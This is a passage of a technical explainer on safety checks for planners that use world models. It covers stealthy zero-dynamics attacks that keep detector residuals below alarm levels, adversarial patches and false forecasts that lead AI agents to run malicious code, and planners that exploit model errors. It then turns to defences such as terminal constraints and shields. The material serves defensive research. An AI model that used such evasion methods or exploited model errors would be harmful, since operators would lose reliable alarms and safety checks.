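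How a check fails depends on what it tests. Suppose a checker knows the attacker's inputs and simulates both variables for 20 steps. It finds $x_2$ at 0.38 and accepts the plan. This is a truncation failure, because six more steps would have shown the violation. A checker that tests only $x_1$ would accept the plan even after a thousand steps, because its definition of an unsafe state leaves out the variable that causes the harm. The definition in *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) covers both cases, since it requires only that the output show no response during the detection interval.

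An operator watching a running system usually does not know the attacker's inputs. The detector in Teixeira and colleagues' model predicts the sensor readings from the commands the controller meant to send and raises an alarm if the measurements differ too much. In the example, the predicted and measured values of $x_1$ are both 0, so the detector leaves its estimate of $x_2$ unchanged. A planner that relies on that estimate starts its rollout from the wrong state, so even a perfect simulator gives the wrong forecast.

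The operator can prevent the harm until late in this attack. If the operator cuts off the attacker's input at step 25, $x_2$ falls from 0.95 to 0.48 one step later and keeps shrinking, so an alarm just before the limit would still leave enough time to act.

### An experiment with four water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues tried the attack on a laboratory system of four connected water tanks. A remote computer controlled two pumps over a wireless network and ran the detector. The researchers set up the tanks to give the system a zero of the growing kind and counted an empty or overflowing tank as unsafe. The detector raised an alarm when the gap between predicted and measured readings reached 0.40.

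The attack on both pumps began after about 30 seconds and raised that gap slightly. Tank 3 was empty at about 55 seconds, while the gap was still below the alarm level. Shortly afterwards, one pump reached its limit and could no longer follow the attacker's commands. The gap then rose steeply and set off the alarm, too late to prevent the violation.

In a second test, the researchers arranged the tanks so that the system had no growing zero. Starting at about 70 seconds, they slowly added a constant error to the signals of one pump and one sensor. Tank 4 overflowed at about 225 seconds. They then removed the error, and the tanks returned to their normal levels. The detector never raised an alarm. A slow enough attack can go unnoticed even without a growing zero, because it keeps every deviation below the alarm level. Both tests used one small system and a detector threshold that the researchers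 chose for illustration, so they show that the attacks can work on real equipment but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

### What limits the attack

The calculated inputs keep the output at exactly zero only if the hidden state starts at the right value. Suppose $x_2$ starts at 0 instead of 0.01. The first input then has nothing to cancel, and the output jumps to −0.01. It shrinks to −0.005 and then −0.0025 over the next two steps, while $x_2$ grows almost as before and still passes 1 at step 26. If the alarm level is 0.05, the operator receives no warning. *Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking* (2022) notes that an attacker can also steer the system to the required starting state before beginning the attack.

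*A Zero-stealthy Attack for Sampled-data Control Systems via Input Redundancy* (2018) explains that attackers in practice start with a signal small enough to keep this initial disturbance below the alarm level. Reducing the first input from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the disturbance ten times smaller but delays the violation from step 26 to step 38. The attacker cannot make up the time with faster growth, because the system fixes the growth rate at 20% per step.

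The attacker also needs an accurate model. Suppose the true coefficient in the second equation is −0.65 rather than −0.7. The inputs no longer cancel $x_2$ completely, and the remainder grows along with the attack. The output passes the alarm level of 0.05 at step 25, so an error of about 7% in one coefficient gives the operator one step to react before $x_2$ passes 1. However, *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) describes a version of the attack that allows for uncertainty about the system and still has a negligible effect on the output.

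Weak actuators also offer some protection. If the input in the example cannot exceed 0.5 in size, the attacker reaches that limit at step 22. The output passes the alarm level at step 23, and $x_2$ levels off at 0.7 without reaching 1. Teixeira and colleagues warn that the attack is particularly dangerous where actuators are more powerful than they need to be. In their experiment, the pump reached its limit only after the tank was empty.

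### Defences

The most direct defence is to measure more. A sensor on $x_2$ would expose the attack in the example immediately. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the sideways motion of a car, using simulated attacks and the measurements of a real sport utility vehicle (SUV). When the car's only output was sideways acceleration, an attack could hide sideways and turning motion, but the hidden motion died away. When the car's centre of gravity was moved 10 centimetres further from the front axle, the hidden motion grew without limit. If the car also measures its rate of turn, the attacker has no zero to use. The simulations used a simplified linear model, which may not hold once a car starts to slide out of control.

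Extra sensors can be expensive or impossible to fit, so other defences change the system that the attacker has to predict. In a network of machines, the operator can switch which machines exchange information, so that inputs the attacker calculated for one arrangement become detectable under the next. Mao, Jafarnejadsani and colleagues (2019), in *Detectability of Intermittent Zero-Dynamics Attack in Networked Control Systems*, consider an attacker who knows about this defence and therefore pauses before each switch, recalculates the inputs and resumes afterwards. The researchers work out which arrangements to use and which machines to monitor so that the operator can still detect the attack.

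The operator can also attach an *auxiliary system*, which receives the same inputs as the machine but has no zeros. The attacker's inputs then change the auxiliary system's output even though the machine's output stays the same. Earlier designs assumed the attacker could not tamper with the auxiliary system's messages. Eslami and Khorasani (2025), in *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication*, drop this assumption. In their design, each reading determines when the auxiliary system will send the next one. The control centre calculates the expected times itself and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack. Eslami and Khorasani report that this works even against an attacker who knows both systems and can alter every message, though they tested it only in simulation.

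A defence against one hidden attack may do nothing against another. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes *watermarking*, in which the operator adds a known signal to the commands and looks for its effect in the measurements. This can expose an attacker who plays back old sensor recordings, because the recordings lack the current signal. It would not expose the attack in the example, because the effects of different inputs add up in a linear system. The watermark would appear in $x_1$ as expected, and the attack would still add nothing to $x_1$.

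### Tampering with the forecast

An attacker can also corrupt the forecasts a planner uses to compare plans, without changing the plans themselves. The resulting model error is deliberate, but a planner can also exploit errors that nobody planted. As in the icy road example, simulating more steps does not help.

Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, tested such an attack on two systems that use world models. DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts, and TD-MPC2 uses short rollouts to plan as it acts. The researchers left both models unchanged and placed a small, specially designed patch in the systems' input images. They reasoned that a planner's choice depends on the order of its options, not their exact scores, so an attacker only has to change the ranking of the few best ones.

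On three simulated movement tasks, the patch cut TD-MPC2's total reward by 92% to almost 100%, while a random patch cut it by 2% to 51%. DreamerV3 was tested on two of these tasks, where it lost only 19% and 23%, and on three others, where it lost between 10% and 70%. A random patch barely affected DreamerV3 on any of the five. On four Atari games, a random patch was nearly as damaging as the designed one, so those results provide little evidence about attacks on planning in particular. Standard image filters weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attacker had full access to the model, and the researchers measured lost reward rather than safety violations.

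Software agents can receive false forecasts too. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer and use a text-based world model to predict the results. They report that attackers could cause wrong predictions with up to 95% success. An agent that trusts such a prediction may run malicious code or reveal private data. Imgrund and colleagues argue that some of this risk is inherent in any approximate world model, though they recommend ways to reduce it.

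Corrupted observations also make it harder to distinguish truncation from model error by rerunning the plan in an accurate simulator. If an attacker has altered the camera image, even an accurate simulator will start from the wrong state, so investigators have to reconstruct the true starting state first.

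## Why not simply run the rollout for longer?

A longer rollout fixes truncation when the simulator is accurate and the designer knows $H^*$, the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable state and the violation. For the car travelling at 20 metres per second, five seconds of correct physics were enough to reject the bad plan. But many planners rely on learned models, whose errors grow with every extra step. Extra steps also multiply the possible plans, and a planner that compares more of them is more likely to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

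### How prediction errors compound

A world model takes its own predictions as input, so the second step of a rollout starts from a slightly wrong state, and the errors from each step carry over into all later steps.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large the total error can become. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting state. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Each new step multiplies the existing error by at most $K$ and adds at most $\Delta$, so after $n$ steps

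$$\text{error} \leq \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the limits are:

| Steps | $K = 0.9$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 12 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore be enough for a very long rollout in one system but only a very short one in another. These are upper limits on the accumulated error, and real errors may partly cancel.

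In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained neural networks to predict simulated systems whose stability they could adjust. In stable systems, the prediction error soon settled at a constant level. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable systems it diverged too fast to plot. The system's behaviour affected the error more than the design or training of the network.

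Many safety checks concern unstable systems. When a walking robot starts to fall, its lean grows, and so does any error in the predicted lean. Contact can also magnify small errors, since a tiny error in a gripper's position can determine whether it catches a cup or knocks it over. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists ways to limit compounding error, such as combining several models or keeping rollouts short, and concludes that none eliminates it.

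In a system with random outcomes, a model's error can be measured by how much probability it assigns to the wrong next states. Suppose this is at most a fraction $\delta$ at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that after $t$ steps the predicted and true probabilities still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed overlap is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

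This limits what a safety check can guarantee. If the model predicts no chance of a violation within $H$ steps, and a crashed car stays crashed in both the model and reality, the true chance of a violation within those steps is at most $1-(1-\delta)^H$. With $\delta = 0.01$, this upper bound is about 10% for a 10-step forecast and 63% for a 100-step forecast.

### More steps mean more plans

The car's driver has three actions to choose from each second, so every extra second triples the number of possible plans. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shows that if a task lasts $T$ steps, offers $A$ actions at each step and requires a planner to look $W$ steps ahead, some algorithm can learn to act well in it from at most $T^2A^W$ samples. For a 600-second drive, that limit is about 29 million samples with $W = 4$ and 21 billion with $W = 10$. Many tasks are easier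 than this worst case, and a smaller exponent was enough in 82% of the paper's test environments.

A planner that can test only a fixed number of plans covers a smaller share of the possible plans as the rollout gets longer. If it can test 300, it can cover all 81 four-second plans for the car but only 0.5% of the 59,049 ten-second ones. A checker avoids this problem if it tests only a single plan followed by one emergency manoeuvre, but the planner still has to search the larger set.

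### Longer rollouts can still pay off

Despite these costs, longer rollouts sometimes improve planning. In the robot-arm experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, the planner replanned after every step and succeeded in 30% of episodes with a five-step rollout. With a thirty-step rollout, it succeeded in 52% using six times as much computation, and in 47% when the researchers held computation constant. The model had been trained on rollouts of only five steps, but it could still pick out an expert's actions when it predicted thirty steps ahead. A model 81 times larger made better predictions but did not let a five-step planner choose actions reliably over a longer distance.

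*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rollouts, often 64 to 512 steps. The system learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything in the real environment. Researchers usually keep rollouts short in this setting to limit compounding error. Ni and colleagues instead trained several models on the same recordings and ended each rollout where the models disagreed too much. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading alternatives and set new records on seven.

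The versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated future rewards. A planner that stops after $H$ steps adds up the predicted rewards, then adds an estimate of all later rewards, weighted by $\gamma^H$. That estimate tends to be too high when the recorded data contain nothing to correct it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its weight is 95% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500, so a long rollout relies on it much less.

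Both studies measured rewards or completed tasks, but a safety check needs a stricter measure. If a rollout ends early because the models' predictions diverge, the checker has no information about the remaining steps and cannot clear the plan. Several models trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, which comparing their predictions would not reveal.

### When the model reverses the ranking

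A model can be accurate on average and still lead a planner to the wrong choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) therefore looks at how a model ranks *policies*, the rules that determine which action to take in each state. Let $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ be the expected total of discounted rewards for policy $\pi$ according to the model, and $J_T(\pi)$ the same total in reality. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

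$$J_{\hat T}(\pi) > J_{\hat T}(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_T(\pi') > J_T(\pi).$$

The driver who assumed a dry road had such a model. In the simulation, a car that holds its speed for two seconds before braking stops safely and covers more ground than one that brakes at once. On the icy road, the car that brakes late hits the lorry at about 7 metres per second, compared with about 3 for the car that brakes at once. A score that rewards distance and heavily penalises hard collisions would therefore rank late braking higher in the simulation but lower on the road.

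The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the planner can adjust its policy freely. Suppose a policy brakes with 30% probability in some state, and the planner can slightly change this probability and the action probabilities in every other state. The combination of small changes that raises expected reward fastest under the model will usually differ from the one that raises it fastest in reality. The planner can then find a change that improves the policy under the model but makes it worse in reality, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

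Such reversals are impossible only if the model and reality rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. The paper leaves open which conditions would allow a useful imperfect model without reversals when the list of policies is finite.

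This definition treats a reversal between two policies that differ by a millionth of a point the same as one that ends in a crash, so the paper adds a tolerance.

### How far ahead an imperfect model can be trusted

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest reversal the designer will accept, measured in total discounted reward. A reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if one policy earns more than the other by over $\varepsilon$ in the model, but less by over $\varepsilon$ in reality. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the designer accepts a reversal worth up to the maximum reward for one step. The model error $\delta$ is again the largest fraction of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action.

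The *safe horizon* is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H(\varepsilon,\delta)$, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$, whichever policies the planner compares. This limit applies to the effective horizon, not the check horizon $H$.

The proof starts from Lobel and Parr's result. Write $h$ for the effective horizon. For any single policy, the model's estimate of the total reward can differ from the true total by at most

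$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

In a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$, the two preferences add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. The model's errors on the two policies must then also add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. This cannot happen if $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

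| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

A longer horizon gives the model more steps at which to go wrong, and each mistake can affect more of the future, so the possible loss grows roughly with the square of the horizon. A model with an error of 0.0001 is a hundred times more accurate than one with an error of 0.01, but for the same possible loss it allows a horizon only about nine times as long.

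The paper uses a two-state example to show that no formula can guarantee a longer horizon. The example works like a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. At every step, the operator must press one of two buttons, A or B. In the model, A is harmless and each press of B has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, but in reality it is the other way round. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A is worth 11 in the model and always pressing B is worth 10. The true values are 10 and 11, so the reversal is exactly 1. At an effective horizon of 101, the values are 101 and 50.5, and the same 1% error produces a reversal of 50.5.

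Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a planner with little data can do better by planning less far ahead. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from a few short recordings. The planner often did best with a discount factor lower than the one they used to evaluate it, and the best discount factor rose as they added data.

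Their explanation is that a longer horizon gives the planner more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. If only the immediate reward counts, the same policy is best whatever the transitions are, provided no two actions tie. As the discount factor approaches 1, almost any policy can be best under some set of transitions. In problems of this size, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies that always take the same action in a given state can be best. A planner using a model estimated from little data can easily choose the wrong one.

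### Limits of the safe horizon

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. The theorem's error measure also counts a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. If a simulator always places the car one millimetre too far forward, the predicted state never exactly matches the true one, so $\delta$ is 1. The safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is then only 2 steps, even though the simulator may be accurate enough for driving. Asadi and colleagues measure error by distance for this reason.

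Because $\delta$ is a worst case, a single badly modelled state can shorten the safe horizon even if the planner never goes near it. Beyond that horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain, and in many systems the actual reversals will be much smaller than the limit.

The theorem also assumes that the planner discounts the future gradually, while a finite-horizon check ignores everything after step $H$. Lobel and Parr give a version of their formula for a hard cut-off without discounting, and the same proof works with it. For $\varepsilon = 1$, this version guarantees 14 steps with $\delta = 0.01$ and 142 with $\delta = 0.0001$. These horizons are somewhat longer, but a hundredfold improvement in the model still lengthens the horizon only about tenfold.

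A penalty large enough to make late harm count also magnifies the effect of errors in predicting that harm, which shortens the safe horizon considerably. For harm that can take 500 steps to appear, the formula by Thomas and colleagues required a penalty of about 151 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards then range from −151 to 1, so a designer who still wants to exclude reversals worth more than one ordinary step of reward must set $\varepsilon$ to 1/152 of that range. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the safe horizon falls from 101 steps to about 9, far below the effective horizon of 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

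### Searching longer without looking further ahead

A planner can exploit model errors even if the rollout stays the same length. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has optimised until a model misjudges it, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a cat. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, November 2026) examines whether a planner's search can produce the same kind of result. The researchers let planners search for longer and tested the plan they had found after each round.

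In their Wall task, an agent must reach a goal in a world of two rooms joined by a door. Each plan has 25 actions, which the world model processes in five blocks of five. The planner samples 300 plans and keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal. It then samples 300 new plans similar to those 30, and normally repeats this for 30 iterations.

The researchers ran the plan from each iteration in the real simulator on 148 problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. In a longer search, it fell to 28% after 60. Yet throughout the normal 30 iterations, the model predicted that the plans would end closer and closer to the goal. Every plan had 25 actions, so neither truncation nor a longer rollout can explain the decline.

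A plan may have a low predicted cost because it really ends near the goal, or only because the model's forecast for it is too favourable. Good plans stand out early in the search, but later the remaining candidates all look good, and the choice between them depends increasingly on the model's errors. Tian and colleagues measured this by running 50 candidates from the same iteration. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. By iteration 20, this had dropped to 44%.

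They define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of problems that it solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and between 0% and 8% in the other six. A longer search is therefore not always harmful, but designers need to test for the problem.

Much of the Wall result comes from one mistake in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show only one. As a result, the model underestimated how far actions move the agent, although its error on the usual validation data looked normal. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82% and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%.

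Tian and colleagues also looked for warning signs that would identify failing plans. They scored each sign on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a random guess and 1 separates good plans from bad perfectly. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Measures of how unusual a plan's predicted states or actions looked reached at most 0.63. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked right, so those outcomes were little help in identifying the plans that would fail.

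Their remedy, the *round-trip check*, tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions that would lead from one to the other. The planner penalises a plan if this estimate differs from the sum of the plan's own five actions. The network estimates only the sum because many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place. With the check, success on Wall after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76%, and on the cube task from 64% to 79%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in these tests.

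The check did not significantly help planners with low adversarial rates, and success fell in some of those cases. It also tests only whether a plan fits its forecast. A plan can fit its forecast perfectly and still cause harm after the last predicted state, so the check does not protect against truncation.

Replanning hid most of the damage on Wall. When the planner ran with the task's standard settings (10 iterations per search) and could make a second plan, it reached 88% without the check and 89% with it. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can try again, but replanning cannot undo a failure the system can't recover from.

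### When safety needs more foresight than the model can provide

A checker needs an accurate rollout of $H^* + 1$ steps to clear a single action. The physical system determines this length, and the model may not be good enough to stay accurate for that many steps.

Lobel and Parr's overlap result shows how accurate a model must be. Suppose the designer wants a clean forecast to leave at most a 1% risk. The table gives the largest error per step that guarantees this, using one-second steps and the delays from earlier examples.

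| System | Steps needed | Largest error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 metres per second | 5 | 1 in 500 |
| Car at 40 metres per second | 9 | 1 in 900 |
| Submarine with ten hours of oxygen | 36,001 | 1 in 3.6 million |

If the model is good enough, a longer rollout solves the problem, as it may well do for the two cars. If it is not, increasing $H$ leaves fewer steps unchecked but lets more model error build up. Suppose $H^*$ is 100 and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. A 10-step check leaves a risk of up to 10% within those steps and does not examine the next 91. A 101-step check covers the whole period, but the risk could still be as high as 64% after a clean result.

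Errors in a long rollout can make the checker reject harmless plans as well as pass dangerous ones. The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because the planner chooses only among the plans that pass. It therefore tends to select dangerous plans that errors have made look safe.

Replanning removes the accumulated error by replacing the predicted state with a fresh observation, but it doesn't make the next rollout any longer. If the model can be trusted for 10 steps and the harm takes 100 to appear, each new rollout can look safe until the harm is 10 steps away, when it may already have been unavoidable for 90 steps.

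Longer time steps can sometimes resolve the conflict. The submarine's oxygen supply falls at a fairly steady rate, so a simple model can predict it hour by hour. The checker then needs only 11 steps, and an error of about 1 in 1,100 per step is acceptable. The checker can use a separate model with short steps to detect collisions with the ice.

This division fails when a slow harm begins with a quick event. For example, a minor collision with the ice might damage the oxygen supply. The hourly model cannot predict the collision, and the model with short steps cannot reliably follow its effects for ten hours. Even if the designer joins the two models, the long forecast depends on whether the short one predicted the damage correctly.

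## What can be checked at the end of a short rollout instead?

A checker can keep its rollouts short if it also tests the state in which each one ends. For the car, with speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, the remaining distance $d$ must be at least the stopping distance:

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

An *end condition*, called a terminal constraint in control theory, is a requirement on the last state of a rollout. Here, the car must have enough distance left to stop before the obstacle. If it starts 50 metres away and holds 20 metres per second for one second, it has 30 metres left but needs 40 to stop. The checker therefore rejects this plan, which a plain one-second rollout accepted. If the car brakes instead, it has 32.5 metres left at 15 metres per second and needs 22.5, so the plan passes. Holding the speed also passes if the obstacle is 100 metres away. The five-second rollout gave the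 same three results.

The inequality can replace the other four seconds because someone has already worked out the result of braking from every state. This kind of check saves many more simulation steps when harm develops slowly. For the submarine under the ice, the oxygen left at the end of the rollout must last at least as long as the trip to the nearest opening. With this test, a one-second rollout can reject a plan that would otherwise take up to 36,001 steps to expose.

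### Sets that a system never has to leave

An end condition is useful only if a system that meets it can go on meeting it. Let $S_{\text{end}}$ be the set of states that satisfy the condition. It is *control-invariant* if it contains no unsafe state and if

$$\text{for every } s \in S_{\text{end}} \text{ there is an allowed action } a \text{ with } T(s,a) \in S_{\text{end}},$$

where $T$ is the true rule of transition. The definition doesn't require every action to keep the system in the set, only at least one.

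The braking condition defines such a set. During a second of full braking, a car at speed $v$ covers $v - b/2$ metres and slows to $v - b$. Its new stopping distance is

$$\frac{(v-b)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \left(v - \frac{b}{2}\right),$$

so the distance left and the distance needed shrink by the same amount. A car that had enough room before braking still has enough afterwards. The same is true of a car that comes to a stop partway through the second.

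A system in a control-invariant set can stay there forever by choosing a suitable action at each step, so none of the set's states is irrecoverable. The largest such set is the viability kernel described earlier, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. A designer can use a smaller control-invariant set without losing safety, but the checker will then reject some harmless plans.

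### Why the planner never runs out of safe plans

An end condition also protects a planner that replans after every action. Fink gives the standard proof, which assumes an exact model and no disturbances. Suppose the planner has found a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ whose predicted states $s_1, \dots, s_H$ are all safe, with $s_H$ in $S_{\text{end}}$.

1. The system carries out $a_0$. Because the model is exact, it arrives in $s_1$.
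2. The rest of the old plan, $a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$, leads through $s_2, \dots, s_H$, which the checker has already found safe.
3. This plan is one action too short. Since $s_H$ lies in a control-invariant set, some allowed action $a_H$ leads from it to another state in the set.
4. Adding $a_H$ at the end gives a plan of $H$ actions that passes the check.

The same steps apply in every later round, so a planner that has a permitted plan at the start always has one. Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. The planner can choose a better plan than the shifted one.

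Suppose the car starts 100 metres from the obstacle and can only hold its speed or brake. The planner uses two-second rollouts. It always picks the permitted plan that covers the most distance, carries out its first action and replans.

| Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Chosen plan | Left at the end (m) | Needed at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | hold, hold | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | hold, hold | 40 | 40 |
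| 60 | 20 | hold, brake | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 20 | brake, brake | 10 | 10 |
| 22.5 | 15 | brake, brake | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The car brakes at the last possible moment and stops just as it reaches the obstacle, so in practice a designer would measure the distance to a point slightly in front of the obstacle. Without the end condition, the planner would still hold the car's speed 40 metres from the obstacle, because holding and then braking avoids a collision for two more seconds. At 20 metres it would have no permitted plan, and the car would hit the obstacle at 14 metres per second or more.

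### Computing the set exactly

For the car, a formula from school physics gives the set. Fink describes a general method that works backwards from the single state in which the system rests at its target. The method adds every state from which one permitted input leads there, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until the set stops growing.

In Fink's example, where the position must not exceed 10, the result for that limit is a list of ten inequalities. They are equivalent to requiring that the position stays within the limit after each of the next ten steps of full braking:

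$$p + 0.05\left(kv - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right) \leq 10, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 10.$$

This condition let Fink's other five-step controller succeed by making it brake fully from the start. Fink also shows that with this set, the rollout's length no longer affects which starting states the controller can handle.

Exact computation works for small systems with simple equations. According to Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, it is not feasible in general for nonlinear systems, which include most robots. Dividing the state into a grid is practical only when there are few variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 combinations, but the angles and speeds of a three-joint arm give a trillion.

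An engineer can instead look for a smaller set with a simple shape and prove that it is control-invariant. Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025), in *Safe-by-Design*, do this with polynomials. Once they have the set, they need no rollout. Their controller only limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the set, and the limit gets stricter as the system gets closer.

For the car, let the margin be $d - v^2/2b$, and suppose it may shrink at a rate of at most its current size per second. At 20 metres per second and 80 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 40 metres. Holding that speed shrinks it by 20 metres per second, which is within the limit. At the same speed but 50 metres from the obstacle, the margin is only 10 metres, so the car must slow by at least 2.5 metres per second every second.

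Olucak and colleagues prove that their controller stays in the set and settles at its target, provided the equations of motion are exact. The controller solves a small optimisation problem at each moment, which suits a spacecraft with little computing power. They report that it computes much faster than other current methods in simulated satellite manoeuvres. The difficult part is finding the polynomials in advance.

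### Ending at rest or with a backup manoeuvre

A designer who cannot compute a large control-invariant set can require every plan to end with the system at rest. A system at rest can stay where it is, so the rest states form a control-invariant set that needs no calculation. Lunardi and colleagues point out that this requirement can drastically reduce the number of states from which the controller finds a plan.

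If every plan must end with the car stopped, a parked car with a one-second rollout and one action per second could never set off, because any plan that moves it ends with the car still moving. To drive at 20 metres per second, the car needs one second for the next action and four to stop, so the rollout must again be five seconds long.

*Model predictive shielding* reduces the computation needed for these longer rollouts by simulating a single path. Like Goodall and Belardinelli's safeguard, the shield lets an agent act only if a backup policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, must bring the system to rest within a set number of steps. The designer doesn't have to specify the set of recoverable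 states in advance.

The method assumes that being at rest is safe, which is false for an aircraft in flight or a car on a level crossing. It also depends on the quality of the backup policy. If that policy can only brake, a car will not pass an obstacle it could easily steer around.

This caution can prevent a system from doing its job. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent had to reach a goal inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. The shield pushed the agent back whenever it tried to pass through. By the end of training, the shield was intervening about 240 times per episode of at most 500 steps, and most agents never got past the first wall.

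Banerjee and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed backup action with a short search. When the shield rejects an action, a planner looks five steps ahead for the most rewarding path on which the backup policy would still work at every step. The planner scores the end of the path with the agent's estimate of later rewards. In the task with two walls, interventions fell to 24 per episode and the average total reward rose from −0.9 to 13. Across eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened 76% less often than the old one.

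The researchers also compared planners that looked 1, 5 and 9 steps ahead. The one-step planner earned much less reward than the five-step planner and triggered the shield more often. The nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one but ended at the same level. The comparison measured reward and shield interventions, not accidents. The backup test protects the agent at any planning horizon, so a longer horizon makes the agent more useful without making it safer.

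The guarantee requires a perfect model with no randomness. The search also took 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, but the researchers expect faster code to reduce this considerably.

### Learned safe sets

Researchers can also train a neural network to approximate the set. Lunardi and colleagues did this for a simulated arm with three joints. Given the arm's position and direction of motion, their network estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its limits. The end condition requires the predicted speed to be below this estimate by a safety margin, such as 2% or 10%.

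An approximate set can include states from which the arm cannot stop in time. The margin is meant to exclude these states, but the smaller set it leaves may no longer be control-invariant. Suppose a learned set for the car wrongly leaves out every state with a speed of exactly 10 metres per second. A car at 15 metres per second with 22.5 metres left must brake fully, which slows it to 10 by the end of a one-second rollout. That state is outside the learned set, so the planner finds no permitted plan, although the car is still safe.

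After another second of braking, the car is back in the learned set at 5 metres per second. Lunardi and colleagues designed *receding-constraint control* for sets that a system may have to leave briefly. The controller records the last step of its plan at which the predicted state is in the set. In the next round, it requires the system to reach the set one step sooner, which the old plan already achieves. A penalty also steers the end of the new plan back towards the set. Once the plan ends in the set again, the controller moves the requirement to a later step. This version of recursive feasibility needs only a set to which the system can always return within the length of the rollout.

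The researchers also added an emergency stop for the controllers that can run out of permitted plans. The arm follows its last valid plan to a state in the learned set, while a second processor calculates a route from there to a standstill.

Each controller had to move the arm close to the limit of its first joint from the same 100 starting positions. Each rollout covered 35 steps of 5 milliseconds. The table shows the outcomes with a 2% margin and, in the last column, the failures with a 10% margin.

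| Controller | Completed | Stopped safely | Failed | Failed (10% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end condition | 69 | – | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for missing the end condition | 69 | – | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty and emergency stop | 70 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
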